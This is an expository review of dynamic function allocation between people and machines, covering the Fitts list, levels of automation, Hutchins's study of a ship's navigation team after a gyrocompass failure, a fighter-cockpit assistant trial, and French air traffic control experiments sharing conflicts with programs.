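# Dynamic allocation of functions between people and machines, and the coordination rules it requires

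## What it means to allocate functions while work is under way

Function allocation is the division of work between people and machines. For much of the subject's history, designers of systems such as aircraft, power stations and control rooms settled this division once, before anyone used the system, which is called static allocation. In dynamic allocation, designers leave part of the division open, so that a job can pass from a person to a machine, or back, while the work is under way. The subject belongs to human factors, the discipline that fits equipment and procedures to the people who use them, and has its roots in the aviation psychology of the years after the Second World War.

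Dickerson, Watkins and colleagues (2025), in *What Can the History of Function Allocation Tell Us About the Role*, review the field for the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission. They begin by asking of any system whether it must be fully automatic, for safety for instance, and whether it can be. The answer is seldom yes to both, so people and machines divide most tasks between them.

Guy Boy's *Human-Centered Automation* dates the commercial use of autopilots to the 1930s. Autopilots do work that pilots usually do themselves, such as following a flight track or maintaining an altitude. Holding altitude is a function, which is something that must happen for the flight to succeed, whoever does it. A task is a piece of work that someone has set, such as holding 31,000 feet until the air traffic controller clears a descent. The pilot and autopilot are both agents because each performs functions with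 some freedom in how to act. When the pilot engages the autopilot, altitude-holding passes from one agent to the other in a handover. The event or measurement that starts a handover is its trigger, which in this case is the press of a button.

Authority is the right to decide or act, and responsibility is being answerable for the outcome. Boy (2021), in *Socioergonomics*, groups responsibility, accountability and control together under the sharing of authority, but the autopilot shows why it is useful to distinguish authority from responsibility. While it is on, it moves the control surfaces without needing approval for each movement, and the captain is still answerable if the aircraft strays from its altitude.

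### The Fitts list

In the summer of 1950 ten psychologists began work on a research plan for the Air Navigation Development Board, the US body planning future air traffic control. Their editor, Paul Fitts, presented the plan as a joint effort in *Human Engineering for an Effective Air-Navigation and Traffic-Control System* (1951). Its third chapter contains what became the best-known passage in the field, a list of eleven statements about what people do better than "present-day machines" and what machines do better than people. People appeared better at improvising and using flexible procedures, and at exercising judgment, while machines appeared better at repetitive, routine tasks and at doing many different things at once. Read literally, the list means that each function should go to whichever side does it better. For example, the autopilot would hold altitude, and the pilot would decide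 whether to go round a storm.

The recipe's weakness is that it compares people and machines in advance, and so fixes the division of work in advance. *Why the Fitts list has persisted throughout the history of function allocation* (de Winter and Dodou, 2011) collects the objections. The engineer William Rouse pointed out that in many situations either the person or the computer could do a task acceptably, and asked why it should then belong strictly to one of them. Hancock and Scallen argued that designers never know enough about the circumstances in which a function will arise to assign it properly beforehand. A pilot with nothing else to do may hold altitude perfectly well by hand, but may do it less well while working through a checklist after an engine failure, even though the general abilities of pilots and autopilots have not changed. Fitts himself wrote in 1962 that he had fallen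 into the trap of making a list, and called the effort "trivial and somewhat misleading".

De Winter and Dodou nevertheless defend the list. They treat it as a scientific theory meant to explain the allocations designers have already made, and they judge it by six criteria from the philosophy of science: plausibility, explanatory adequacy, interpretability, simplicity, descriptive adequacy and generalisability. On their account, it captures the main regularity of automation, that designers automate a function when the machine outperforms the person and otherwise see little sense in doing so. Newer models include workload or timing but apply less widely. One uses the driver's age, the car's speed and the curvature of the road to calculate how long an in-car system should delay its messages, and de Winter and Dodou doubt that the calculation would work outside the laboratory. They conclude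 that the list has lasted because it is simple and applies nearly everywhere.

This is a persuasive explanation of its long life, but it does little to meet Rouse's objection. A theory of where automation has spread over sixty years can be right and still not help a pilot decide whether to hand over altitude-holding in the next ten seconds. The ranking has also aged. De Winter and Dodou concede that some of the eleven statements may no longer hold, and Dickerson and colleagues observe that machines now rival or exceed people at tasks once thought uniquely human. As more functions can be done well by either people or machines, fewer clearly belong to one or the other, and the choice depends more on who is free and what is happening at the time.

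The 1951 report was in some ways more advanced than its list. It urged great caution in assuming that people can monitor complex automatic machines and take over when the machines fail. A controller, it said, cannot decide intelligently in an emergency without having understood the traffic at that moment and for a short time before it. The report also warned that a pilot who relies too much on the autopilot may lose some skill in flying by hand. Taking over from a failed machine is a handover, so these passages imply that a handover succeeds only if the agent receiving the function already knows the situation and has kept in practice.

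### From fixed levels to a moving division

In *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators*, a study of remotely operated undersea vehicles, Sheridan and Verplank (1978) replaced the choice between manual and automatic control with a scale of ten levels of automation. At level 5 the machine acts once the person has approved. At level 6 it acts unless the person intervenes within a set time, and at the top level it acts alone. In *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation*, Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000) added a second dimension, the type of function being automated: acquiring information, analysing it, choosing an action or carrying the action out. Each type can be automated to a different level. A simple autopilot, for example, automates the last of these almost completely but leaves the choice of altitude to the pilot. The levels became the field's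 standard vocabulary, but they also drew criticism. According to EE World's *Researchers challenge the levels of automation framework in automated vehicles*, David Kaber of North Carolina State University notes the complaint that a level does not identify who is responsible for the outcome.

When a system can change its level of automation during operation, the literature distinguishes between adaptable automation, in which the person decides when to change it, and adaptive automation, in which the machine decides. Taylor (2013), in *What to Automate*, gives the aircraft autopilot as an example of adaptable automation. An aircraft that measured its pilot's workload and engaged the autopilot by itself when the workload grew too high would be adaptive.

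The argument for letting the machine set the level of automation starts with the harm caused by fixed levels. People rely on the automation where they should not, or leave it off where it would help, and their own skills fade. An adaptive system is meant to keep automation low in quiet periods, so that the operator stays in control and in practice, and to raise it when demand rises. To do this, the system needs an accurate assessment of the operator's mental state. It also has to time its changes carefully, because a change of level can itself reduce the operator's performance for a while, as Taylor notes.

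Dynamic allocation also has to move the right function. In Taylor's experiment, 60 students steered a simulated unmanned ground vehicle while watching a video feed for enemies and a map for changes, which was visually demanding but took little manual work. One group had an audible alert for map changes, and the other had an aid that drove the vehicle. Switching the help on and off as demand changed lowered workload for the students with the alert but raised it for those with the driving aid.

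Dickerson and colleagues reviewed 123 sources, of which 111 discussed how to keep people engaged in the work of an automated system. All 111 favoured dynamic over static allocation, and most favoured giving the person control of the switching, partly because operators who start a change themselves are less likely to be surprised by it or to lose track of what is happening. This agreement among authors is weaker evidence than a measured effect, and the review excluded research on driving. Giving the person control, known as adaptable automation, also has a drawback, because pilots have the least attention to spare for arranging relief when they most need it.

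### What a function needs when it moves

Boy defines a function by its role, the context in which that role is valid, and its resources, so moving a function requires the right context and resources to be in place. A postman's role, for example, is to deliver letters. The context includes business hours and a uniform, and the resources include a bicycle, a bag and a delivery procedure. Resources are themselves functions, and they may lie outside the agent. A watch, for instance, relies on its owner to set it and change the battery.

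In this scheme, the autopilot's role is to hold the chosen altitude. Its context of validity is the range of flight conditions its makers designed it for, and its resources include sensors, power, and a pilot who enters the correct altitude. A handover transfers the role instantly but may not transfer the resources needed to perform it. A pilot who switches off the autopilot immediately takes on the role of holding altitude, but may lack a feel for how the aircraft is trimmed or a memory of what it has just been doing. Similarly, an autopilot that has lost a sensor can keep the role, with its panel light still on, when it no longer has the means to perform it.

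Boy also distinguishes an agent's required task from the activity the agent turns it into, which he also calls the effective task. The pilot and the autopilot can have the same required task, word for word, but their activities will differ. The autopilot makes small corrections continuously, while the pilot makes larger ones between glances at the radio panel. Replacing one agent with another therefore changes the work even when the written task stays the same. For a whole crew, prescribed coordination differs from effective coordination in the same way. In his later paper, Boy concludes from this that functions can be allocated at design time and again during operations, when people observe the activity and discover functions that nobody had listed.

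According to Boy, how two agents can coordinate depends on what each knows about the other. If they know nothing about each other, neither understands the other's inputs or outputs, and they may conflict over any resource both need. He calls this competition. It requires synchronisation rules, which determine who gets a contested resource and when, and usually a supervisor, adviser or mediator to apply them. The mediator can be one of the partners or an outsider, and need not explain its decisions so long as the others rely on it. For example, a traffic light mediates between drivers who know nothing of each other's plans.

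Agents that know each other indirectly can cooperate by sharing data. Boy illustrates this with a blackboard where every agent records its actions and checks what the others have recorded before acting. Someone or something has to keep the data consistent, and rules are still necessary for when agents compete for the same resource. An airliner's flight management system, the onboard computer that stores the route, works roughly like such a blackboard. The pilots enter the route, the computer derives targets from it, and the autopilot steers to the targets. If one pilot changes the route and the other doesn't notice, the autopilot will follow a route that only one of them knows about.

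Direct communication demands the most of agents. They exchange messages in a common language towards a common goal, and they need matching models of the task and its setting. A machine also needs a model of its user. Boy holds that agents can hardly cooperate by talking to each other without this common ground. Cockpits of the 1990s fell well short of it. Boy quotes the psychologist Christopher Wickens, who reported that pilots' responses to advanced automation amounted to asking what it had done, why, and what it would do next. Pilots had to work out the answers from the aircraft's behaviour.

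### Taskwork, teamwork and the rules

Taskwork is work on the job itself, such as keeping an aircraft level, and teamwork is what agents do to stay coordinated with each other. Moving taskwork from one agent to another creates teamwork. Once the autopilot holds the altitude, the pilot has to select a mode, enter a figure, check that the machine has accepted both, watch it, and be ready to take the function back. The pilot had none of these tasks when flying by hand. Boy counts at least five modes for changing altitude through a flight management system, so choosing one is also work. Parasuraman and colleagues make the general point that automation changes what people do and can impose new coordination demands on them.

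A handover therefore helps only if it frees more attention than it takes to arrange. If the pilot needs a minute to arrange it and gains half a minute of free attention, the handover was a mistake. Dynamic allocation also adds work, because everybody has to keep track of the current division of tasks. Begum and Aqlan (2025), in *Function Allocation in Human-Machine Teaming*, found that communication, coordination and clarity about responsibilities recurred across the 17 studies they examined closely, though several of the allocation schemes had passed tests only in simulation. Some researchers hold that allocation is the wrong frame for designing joint work, but a person or a machine must still be responsible for tasks such as holding the altitude at any given moment.

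Coordination rules limit this extra work. Each rule specifies who may move a function, what signal prompts the move, how the others learn of it, or whose instruction prevails. Good rules are hard to write, and regulators have little guidance to work from. Dickerson and colleagues describe an evaluation of the US nuclear commission's guidance. The guidance proved sufficient for reviewing how an adaptive system monitors the plant and detects failures, but insufficient on triggering conditions and the operator's changing role.

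Any set of rules has to answer five questions, and the first is which functions can move between people and machines. Clamann (2003), in *The Effects of Levels of Invocation Authority on Adaptive Automation of Various*, lists this among the decisions that designers of adaptive automation must make. A function can move whole or in part. For example, the machine may identify targets while the person decides what to do about them.

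A person's request, a threshold that the designers set beforehand, or a live measurement of the operator or the workload may trigger a reallocation. In one assembly scheme that Dickerson and colleagues describe, the robot receives more of the tasks when its human partner slows down or makes too many errors, and gives them up again when the partner recovers. If the trigger is too sensitive, work will pass back and forth endlessly, and the agents will lack stability, the ability to return to orderly working after a disturbance.

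Who decides on a change in allocation is separate from what triggers it, since a machine may detect an overload and still have to ask before acting. Clamann treats the choice of who decides as a design decision. The others involved also need to know about the change, including, in a two-pilot cockpit, the pilot who did not initiate it. Dickerson and colleagues recommend that displays show the machine's status, availability and actions, and that operators be able to redirect or disengage it.

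The rules must also cover unanswered requests and conflicting instructions. On Sheridan and Verplank's scale, an unanswered request stops the machine at level 5 but lets it go ahead at level 6. Which rule is safer depends on whether acting or waiting does more harm. Conflicting instructions require an order of precedence that every agent knows in advance, because there may be no time to agree on one once the conflict begins.

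## Prescribed and effective coordination on a ship's bridge and in a fighter cockpit

Written rules seldom cover everything that a change of allocation requires, so the people doing the work have to supply the rest. The anthropologist Edwin Hutchins recorded a navigation team doing this on a US Navy helicopter carrier, which he calls the *Palau*, when its gyrocompass failed as it was entering harbour. He analysed the episode in a paper, *Organizing Work by Adaptation* (1991), and in his book *Cognition in the Wild* (1995).

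### The lost gyrocompass

Before satellite navigation, a crew near the shore found its position from landmarks. Cosma Shalizi describes the procedure in *Naval Collective Intelligence* (1998), a review of the book. The quartermaster of the watch picks three landmarks that appear on the chart. Sailors measure each landmark's bearing, or direction from the ship, and a colleague draws the three bearings as lines on the chart. The lines form a small triangle, and the ship is somewhere inside it. One person with enough time could do all of this alone, but close to shore the Navy wants a new position, or fix, every few minutes. Several sailors therefore share the job under a fairly rigid protocol. For instance, some take the bearings and another tells them when to do so.

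For plotting on the chart, sailors need true bearings, which are measured clockwise from true north. A gyrocompass finds true north with a spinning rotor, and the sighting instruments on the bridge repeat its reading, so a sailor who sights a lighthouse can read off its true bearing. After an engineering breakdown disabled the *Palau*'s gyrocompass, the sailors could take only relative bearings, which are measured clockwise from the ship's bow. To convert these to true bearings, they had to use a magnetic compass to find which way the bow was pointing.

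A magnetic compass needs two corrections. Variation is the angle between true north and magnetic north, and it differs from place to place, as the navigation handbook known to sailors as Bowditch explains in its chapter *Compasses*. Deviation is the error that the ship's own iron causes, and it changes with the ship's heading. The full sum is:

true bearing = relative bearing + compass heading + deviation + variation

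Easterly corrections are positive and westerly ones negative. Suppose a lighthouse lies 310° clockwise from the bow, which puts it to the left, and the magnetic compass reads 075°. Deviation on that heading is 2° west and the local variation is 14° east. The sum is 310 + 75 − 2 + 14 = 397, and subtracting 360° gives a true bearing of 037°.

Each bearing takes three additions, so a fix from three landmarks takes nine. But if the ship holds its course while the sailors take their sightings, the last three terms are the same for every landmark. Someone can add them once, to get a true heading of 087°, and then add each relative bearing to that, which reduces the total to five additions. This also makes the work easier to share, because one person can keep the heading up to date while another adds the bearings. The formula doesn't specify who should do which part.

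Leaving the 2° of deviation out of the sum moves the line by about 140 yards for a landmark two nautical miles away. If the team leaves it out of all three bearings, the lines all turn by the same angle and usually form a larger triangle than they should. The person plotting can then see that something is wrong, but can't tell from the triangle alone whether the cause is a missing term, an arithmetic error or a badly taken bearing.

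In terms of function allocation, the breakdown triggered a handover that nobody chose. The team immediately had to take over converting the bearings, with the next fix due within minutes, but it lacked resources such as a method and people with time to use it.

### Settling into a new division of labour

According to Hutchins, the team searched rather chaotically for ways to do the calculation and to divide it among its members before it settled on a stable arrangement. In retrospect, the arrangement looked like one you would hope a designer would produce.

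Hutchins argues that the team's division of mental work came mostly from adjustments individuals made to what looked to them like their own immediate task. Some of the team's changes did come from conscious reflection, but he finds it often misleading to explain a reorganisation of work, as people usually do, by pointing to an outside designer or group member who thought it out. For example, a sailor might call out the corrected heading because a colleague is waiting for it, and do so again at the next fix because it helped the first time. After a few fixes the two would have a procedure that neither had proposed. In Hutchins's account, the team's solution was present in what the sailors did before any of them had it in mind, and they may have learned it as a procedure afterwards.

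His evidence, a detailed record of the team at work, can show that an arrangement appeared in people's actions before anyone put it into words. It is weaker evidence that nobody thought of the arrangement first, since a busy sailor may see a better way to divide a calculation and start using it without saying so.

The team was well prepared to improvise. In an earlier paper, summarised in AcaWiki's *The technology of team navigation*, Hutchins found that even the ordinary division of labour looked little like the nominal one, because sailors often helped with each other's tasks. They understood one another's jobs because they had worked in several of the positions, and they stood close enough to see a colleague's work and step in. The ship's records show little of this. *Career Trajectory Through Different Roles*, a University of St Andrews web page on the study, notes that readings and bearings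 can be traced to a role, but that when people swap roles only the staff know who did what.

These conditions limit how far the case generalises. Shalizi objects that Hutchins checked his ideas against one task on a couple of Navy ships, where people had been redesigning the social system for centuries. Another group, without the shared training and the strict routine for reporting bearings, might have taken much longer to settle, or never settled at all. We also can't tell from one recorded success how often teams in the same position fail. Shalizi also argues that the case does not rule out ordinary problem-solving by individuals who happen to have colleagues around them. This is a fair objection to Hutchins's broader theory that the whole team is a thinking system, but the observation that the team reorganised its work without a plan does not depend on that theory.

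*Cognition distribuée et Cours d'action* (2020) quotes Hutchins as writing in 2006 that critics had faulted his book for saying so little about the people in the navigation situation. He digitised his ship videos and reanalysed them to see how the team adapts to disturbances. *Embodied Practices of Ship Navigation* reports his hypothesis that part of the team's robustness came from the way navigators use their bodies.

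Mariners still expect to lose instruments, now to cyberattacks as well as breakdowns. In *Batten the Hatches* (2026), a study of how military mariners respond to cyber incidents, 10 of 16 participants wanted to add people to the navigation team, either technical experts or more navigators. Their backups included spare GPS receivers, isolated electronic navigation systems and manual techniques, though several thought that reliance on electronics had eroded the manual skills. Bowditch advises mariners whose systems disagree to assume they have lost capability, navigate conservatively and diagnose the problem later. These prescriptions are sensible, but they don't specify how the larger team should divide the calculations.

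### Prescribed work and real work

French-language ergonomists had terms for this gap long before the *Palau* lost its gyrocompass. In *L'analyse du travail* (1955), André Ombredane and Jean-Marie Faverge separated the demands of a job from the way workers meet them. Later ergonomists contrasted *travail prescrit*, the work an organisation prescribes, with *travail réel*, the work people actually do. In 1983, Jacques Leplat and Jean-Michel Hoc similarly distinguished a task, meaning a goal and the conditions for reaching it, from the activity of the person who carries it out. Researchers writing in English made a similar contrast. *ordering actors* quotes Julian Orr, who studied photocopier technicians, on the possible conflict between "work as doing" and work as described or prescribed, and cites Hutchins's 1991 paper as another example.

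A work-to-rule strike shows how much an organisation depends on unwritten practices. The strikers stay at their posts and do exactly what the procedures require, including every check that people normally shorten, and the service slows down or stops. The political scientist James C. Scott gives the example of Paris taxi drivers, who in disputes with the city bring traffic to a halt by obeying the traffic code to the letter. They withdraw only the small accommodations that other road users count on. Strikers presumably choose the slowest reading of each rule, so the tactic exaggerates how much the service depends on unwritten practices, but it would not work if the written procedures were enough to run the service.

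In *The machine as a partner*, Boy and Morel (2022) apply Boy's version of the distinction to machines as well as people. On a flight, for example, the planned trajectory is the task, and the trajectory the pilot flies is the result of the activity.

*Orchestrating Human Systems Integration* (Boy, 2020) extends the idea from single agents to groups by comparing an organisation to an orchestra. Designers are the composers, and the tasks they write are the scores. Conductors coordinate the activity during the performance, human and machine operators are the musicians, and users are the audience. Prescribed coordination is the composer fitting the parts together in advance, and effective coordination is the conductor and musicians keeping together as they play. The comparison suits planned work better than emergencies. On the *Palau*, the existing procedure relied on the gyrocompass, and the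 crew had to rearrange their tasks during the operation without a designer to help.

### Emergent functions in a simulated fighter

Boy and Morel based their design method, PRODEC, on the gap between task and activity. The name combines "procedural" and "declarative". The procedural part is a step-by-step account of the work, which the designers collect from experienced practitioners. The declarative part describes the system's human and machine functions and structures.

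Designers using PRODEC analyse the task, derive functions from it and build a prototype. They then watch people use the prototype in a simulation, correct the task analysis based on what they saw, and repeat the cycle until the results satisfy them. To compare the planned task with the observed activity, they draw both as flow diagrams in the same notation. An emergent function is one that the work turned out to need but that appears only in the diagram of observed activity.

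The researchers developed the method mainly in MOHICAN, a project funded by the French defence procurement agency on virtual assistants for fighter pilots. From pilots' accounts of missions, they identified three processes that run all the time, such as piloting, and eight that start when needed, such as avoiding threats from the ground. The analysis yielded 21 functions, each with the role, context and resources that Boy's definition of a function requires. They then proposed how to divide the work between the pilot and the assistant.

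Three fighter pilots took part in five rounds of simulation, each lasting about an hour. They flew a single-pilot cockpit with a virtual assistant, JESTER, to which they could delegate tactical functions by voice or from a menu. A person secretly performed some of the voice functions in place of the machine, so the researchers could test them before they were built. The missions combined planned attacks on ground targets, interceptions of other aircraft, and targets that came up during the flight. The researchers made each round harder than the last by adding threats, making targets harder to identify, and reducing the margins of time and fuel.

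Comparing the diagrams after the first round showed that the pilot needed to be reminded of the safe altitude and heading. The researchers added this function to the next version of JESTER, and more functions followed. In his workshop slides, *Is the machine a partner or a tool?* (2022), Boy lines up one pilot's activity diagrams from all five rounds and marks several emergent functions on them.

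Pilots trusted the assistant's altitude reminder and worked with it readily when the mission was fairly easy, but their trust fell sharply when the mission became harder and took up more of their attention. This is a serious weakness, because an overloaded pilot is the one most likely to lose track of a safe altitude. A pilot who stops trusting the reminder also has to check the altitude personally, so the function moves back to the pilot even though the design still assigns it to the machine.

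Trust depended so much on the situation that the researchers wanted to track how busy the pilot was, and the last version of JESTER calculated a workload index in real time. Boy and Morel report that heart-rate measurements overlapped with the index "very significantly". The correlation, described in the slides as strong, was 0.53 for one pilot's flight of about fifty minutes. The index therefore accounts for about 28% of the variation in that pilot's heart rate (0.53 squared). The events marked on the graph also include the pilot explaining how far to trust the assistant, a task that the experiment required but that would not arise on a mission.

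The trial shows that comparing the two diagrams can reveal functions that experts left out of their own accounts. We can't establish from it how much the added functions helped, because the missions grew harder as the assistant improved, the pilots had more practice each time, and most of the criteria relied on interviews and questionnaires. Boy and Morel describe the study as essentially methodological.

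The sailors found their own arrangement and used it immediately, whereas in MOHICAN analysts identified the missing function and programmers wrote it into the next version. Some groups of AI agents can now write such discoveries into rules for themselves. *Relic* (2026) describes a system of agents that develop software together. After repeated failures at the points where separate pieces of code connected, the agents adopted a rule that any change to a shared interface must match the written specification and come with current test results. An agent proposed the rule at step 12 of the run, the group adopted it at step 21, and it was amended twice by step 59. A comparison team with fixed roles accepted 168 small changes but completed two of the larger contributions those changes were meant to build, while the Relic team accepted 118 small changes and completed 76 larger contributions. This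 is a single matched case, and the Relic agents adopted other rules too, so the figures don't isolate the effect of this one.

### When adjustment becomes drift

Unwritten adjustments can, however, be dangerous. In April 1994 two US fighters shot down two US Army helicopters over northern Iraq, killing all 26 people aboard. Scott Snook, in *Friendly Fire* (2000), partly blames what he calls practical drift. Over time each unit had replaced the written rules with habits that suited its own work, while assuming the other units still followed the rules. The helicopter crews, for example, did not switch to the radio frequency the fighters used inside the no-fly zone.

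Dekker (2003), in *Failure to adapt or adaptations that fail*, argues that operators are in a double bind. They can follow a procedure when the situation calls for departing from it, or depart from it and find that their adaptation fails. Enforcing procedures more strictly reduces the second risk but increases the first. Dekker would rather have organisations find out why practice differs from procedure and help people get better at judging when and how to adapt.

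Designers can use PRODEC to look for such differences, but the method doesn't determine which ones are good. Boy and Morel measure operational performance partly by the distance between the prescribed task and the activity, and they investigate when that distance passes a threshold. Someone who knows the work then has to decide whether the departure is a pilot's error, a bad habit or the first sign of a function that the designers missed.

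A bad adjustment was easier to notice on the ship than in the helicopters. On the *Palau*, a wrong sum could spoil the next fix within minutes, in front of colleagues who knew how to do the calculation. Over Iraq, the helicopter crews' habit caused no visible trouble until the day of the shootdown, and the fighter pilots had no way of noticing it. Local adjustment is therefore much safer among people who can see each other's work and its results than between separate groups that rely on each other to follow a rule, as two aircrews do when a collision-avoidance system tells one to climb and the other to descend.

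## Air traffic controllers sharing conflicts with a machine

The two controllers who manage a sector of airspace have much the same advantage as the sailors on the *Palau*. They sit side by side, understand each other's jobs and can see each other's work. From the late 1980s, engineers at the University of Valenciennes in France ran simulator experiments in which a computer program could take over some of the aircraft conflicts from the controllers. The engineers varied who decided which conflicts the program received.

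Aircraft are in conflict when they will pass too close to each other unless at least one of them changes course or altitude. The radar controller watches the traffic, talks to the pilots and resolves conflicts. The planning controller agrees with controllers in neighbouring sectors how aircraft will enter and leave, looks ahead for conflicts, and tries to keep the radar controller's workload manageable. When a sector filled up, French control centres used to split it in two. *Cooperation between Humans and Machines* (Lemoine, Debernard and colleagues, 1996) argues that this remedy had reached its limit, because smaller sectors need more coordination across their borders and make conflicts harder to resolve, and proposes relieving the radar controller instead.

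### Assigning conflicts in SPECTRA V1

The program, SAINTEX, could resolve only conflicts between two aircraft in level flight, by turning one of them and later putting it back on course. These conflicts were shareable, and the radar controller had to deal with all the others. The first simulator, SPECTRA V1, offered two ways of allocating the shareable conflicts.

In explicit allocation, the radar controller decided which conflicts to give SAINTEX. The controller was initially responsible for every conflict, and the screen marked the shareable ones in colour and showed the turn that SAINTEX proposed and the deadline for ordering it. A controller who felt overloaded could pass a conflict to SAINTEX, and could change the allocation later. In implicit allocation, the computer estimated the demands of the current tasks, and when they exceeded a set maximum it gave SAINTEX the shareable conflict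 with the nearest deadline. The controller could not reverse this. Explicit allocation is therefore a form of adaptable automation, and implicit allocation a form of adaptive automation.

Nine qualified controllers worked first without help, then with explicit allocation, then with implicit allocation. The simulated traffic, with 40 to 50 aircraft an hour and about 20 conflicts, was meant to overload them. Lemoine and colleagues measured safety as the ratio of near misses to conflicts, and economy as the fuel each aircraft burned divided by the theoretical figure for its route. The controllers also rated their workload on a standard questionnaire, the Task Load Index.

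Controllers performed better with either kind of sharing than without help, and they did best on safety with implicit allocation. Eight of the nine rated the unaided run as the most demanding. They were evenly split on whether implicit or explicit allocation was less demanding, with four choosing each.

The order of the runs weakens the safety result. All nine controllers did the conditions in the same order, so they had the most practice with the simulator when they reached implicit allocation. The experimenters changed the traffic scenario between runs so that controllers couldn't rely on remembering particular conflicts, but controllers could still get better at using the screens. Two hours of training beforehand probably reduced this practice effect without removing it.

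The amount of delegation may also explain part of the difference. Runs in which SAINTEX handled a larger share of the conflicts had fewer near misses per conflict. If the computer assigned SAINTEX more conflicts than the controllers did, implicit allocation would have produced better results for that reason, and controllers might have matched them by delegating more.

The controllers still disliked implicit allocation, because they couldn't change the allocation when SAINTEX's solution was not the best one. Objecting to the lack of a veto is different from objecting to the computer choosing first, but SPECTRA V1 could not separate the two because its implicit mode combined them. Explicit allocation gave the radar controller part of the planning controller's job on top of the usual one, since it required predicting and distributing conflicts as well as resolving them.

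The computer's threshold was also flawed because it was based only on the present workload. A controller with little to do could start resolving a shareable conflict and then face another that SAINTEX couldn't handle. The controller would then be overloaded, and the system had no way to take back the first conflict, even though the machine could have resolved it.

### Giving the allocation to the planning controller

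SPECTRA V2 added the planning controller and a forecast. Over three weeks at the control centre for eastern France, three pairs of qualified controllers handled about 60 aircraft an hour in scenarios built from real traffic. Each pair worked without help, with explicit allocation, and with what the researchers called assisted explicit allocation. The order differed between pairs, which corrected the flaw in the first experiment.

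In the explicit condition the controllers assigned conflicts to SAINTEX themselves, and the planning controller usually did this. In the assisted condition a scheduling program, PLAF, assigned them, and only the planning controller could overrule it. For each of the radar controller's coming tasks, PLAF recorded the earliest start time, the deadline, the duration, and whether SAINTEX could do it. It then looked for groups of tasks that one person could not complete without overlap. For example, suppose three conflicts need four minutes of attention each, and all of them fall between 10:00 and 10:10. That makes twelve minutes of work in a ten-minute window. If SAINTEX can handle one of the three, PLAF assigns it to SAINTEX, and the remaining eight minutes of work fit in the window.

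Assistance mainly improved how the controllers worked. The more they had, the further ahead they planned and the more easily they cooperated. Radar controllers left about a third of the traffic to SAINTEX, and said handing over distant conflicts let them concentrate on the difficult ones. All of them preferred the planning controller to do the allocating, because that person has more information, gets it earlier and may have more time. The scheme avoided a drawback of adaptable automation in the cockpit, where the person who needs relief also has to arrange it.

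Radar controllers also showed signs of complacency, meaning too little inclination to question the machine. They generally left a conflict with SAINTEX once their colleague had put it there. Controllers criticised the machine's work less when they felt less responsible for the allocation. They may have examined its work less closely when PLAF assigned the conflicts, or PLAF and the planning controller may have assigned it more suitable ones. Lemoine and colleagues report that radar controllers kept checking SAINTEX's actions, as they do with the automatic systems they already use. With only three pairs, it is hard to say whether, or how far, their vigilance fell.

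The controllers doubted that SAINTEX would be any use in a real control room. Traffic at the time produced so few conflicts that handing some to the program would have left them with too little to do, and the program took no account of weather, military zones or how pilots behave. In the simulator, controllers sent orders through the screens, so they no longer overheard each other's conversations with pilots and neighbouring sectors and had to search for information they would normally have picked up by listening.

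### Two aircraft or three

The controllers mistrusted SAINTEX partly because it divided the traffic into pairs of aircraft. Suppose AFR124 is flying east and BAW456 is crossing its path from the south at the same altitude, while KLM789 flies alongside AFR124, a few miles to the north. A program that considers two aircraft at a time finds a conflict between AFR124 and BAW456, which it can resolve by turning AFR124 either way. But a left turn takes AFR124 towards KLM789. The controller sees all three aircraft as one problem, and knows that AFR124 should turn right and pass behind BAW456.

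If the controller gives the first two aircraft to the program, the controller is left with the third as a separate problem, whose solution depends on what the program does. Debernard, Guiost and colleagues (2009), in *Integrating human factors in the design of intelligent systems*, conclude that SAINTEX could hamper controllers because it used its own strategy and did not represent conflicts as they did.

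SAINTEX took over a whole task, from detecting the conflict to sending the instructions. This is task allocation, which requires people and machine to divide the overall work into the same tasks. The psychologist Jean-Michel Hoc, who worked with the Valenciennes engineers, contrasted it with function delegation, in which the person defines the task and hands over a function within it, such as calculating the exact turn. Function delegation is less demanding because the machine works within the person's description of the problem and does not have to arrive at the same division of the traffic by itself.

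By Hoc's definition, two agents cooperate when their goals, resources or procedures can interfere with each other and each tries to manage the interference to make the work easier. To do this, they build a shared representation of the situation, called a common frame of reference. It covers the data, the problems they see in it, their strategies, the detailed solutions and the commands that carry them out.

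The engineers looked for this shared representation in an experiment without any support tool. Six teams, each with one planning controller and two radar controllers, managed traffic, and neither radar controller could instruct the other's aircraft. When the researchers coded the conversations between the radar controllers, they found that controllers volunteered information in 58% of the exchanges and asked for it in 15%. Disagreements usually ended with one controller imposing a view (58%) or accepting the other's (19%). The remaining 23% led to negotiation, mostly about strategy. A team that shared its view of the conflicts early had few disagreements later, whereas a team that started late was still sorting out its differences in the last minutes before a conflict, when they were most dangerous.

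### Delegating part of a plan

These findings shaped AMANDA, a system in which controllers delegate part of a plan to a program called STAR. In AMANDA, the common frame of reference is a screen called the common workspace, which controllers and STAR can read and add to. The table shows how this works for the three aircraft above.

| Stage | Entry in the workspace | Who can supply it |
|---|---|---|
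| Problem | A cluster: AFR124, BAW456 and KLM789 | The controllers; STAR can add an aircraft |
| Strategy | A directive: make AFR124 go behind BAW456 | The controllers |
| Solution | A delayed instruction: turn AFR124 30° right at 22:35 | The controllers or STAR |
| Action | The instruction sent to the aircraft | The controllers or STAR |

The directive doesn't specify when AFR124 should turn or by how much. STAR calculates trajectories that comply with it and picks one using criteria such as the distance between aircraft, the number of instructions and the controllers' preferences. If the new trajectory would cause a conflict with another aircraft, STAR adds that aircraft to the cluster to warn the controllers. They can then change the directive, or tell STAR to ignore the extra aircraft and handle it themselves. If they accept the solution and delegate it, STAR checks again for conflicts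 before sending each instruction.

Guiost, Debernard and colleagues, in *Towards a Multi-sector cooperation in Air-Traffic Control supported by a Meta-Common Workspace*, say that strategic activities must be reserved for people so that their decisions don't clash with the machine's. They cite Mica Endsley and David Kaber's experiments with a task inspired by air traffic control. Performance was best when people produced the solutions and the machine carried them out, and worse when the two shared the decision. AMANDA only partly follows this pattern, since STAR also works out the details of the solution.

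Three pairs of professional controllers each tested AMANDA for two days, handling twice the usual number of aircraft. In condition A, they used the workspace with STAR turned off. In condition B, the planning controller defined the clusters and the strategy, and the radar controller judged STAR's solution and decided whether to delegate it. In condition C, the planning controller defined only the clusters, and the radar controller also had to supply the strategy.

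Debernard and colleagues concluded from the workload ratings and a count of each controller's actions that condition B divided the work best. Controllers rated their workload significantly higher in C than in A, while the ratings for B did not differ significantly from either. The program was the same in B and C, so the difference came from how the two controllers divided the work of instructing it. In C, the radar controller, already the busier of the two, also had to write the directives.

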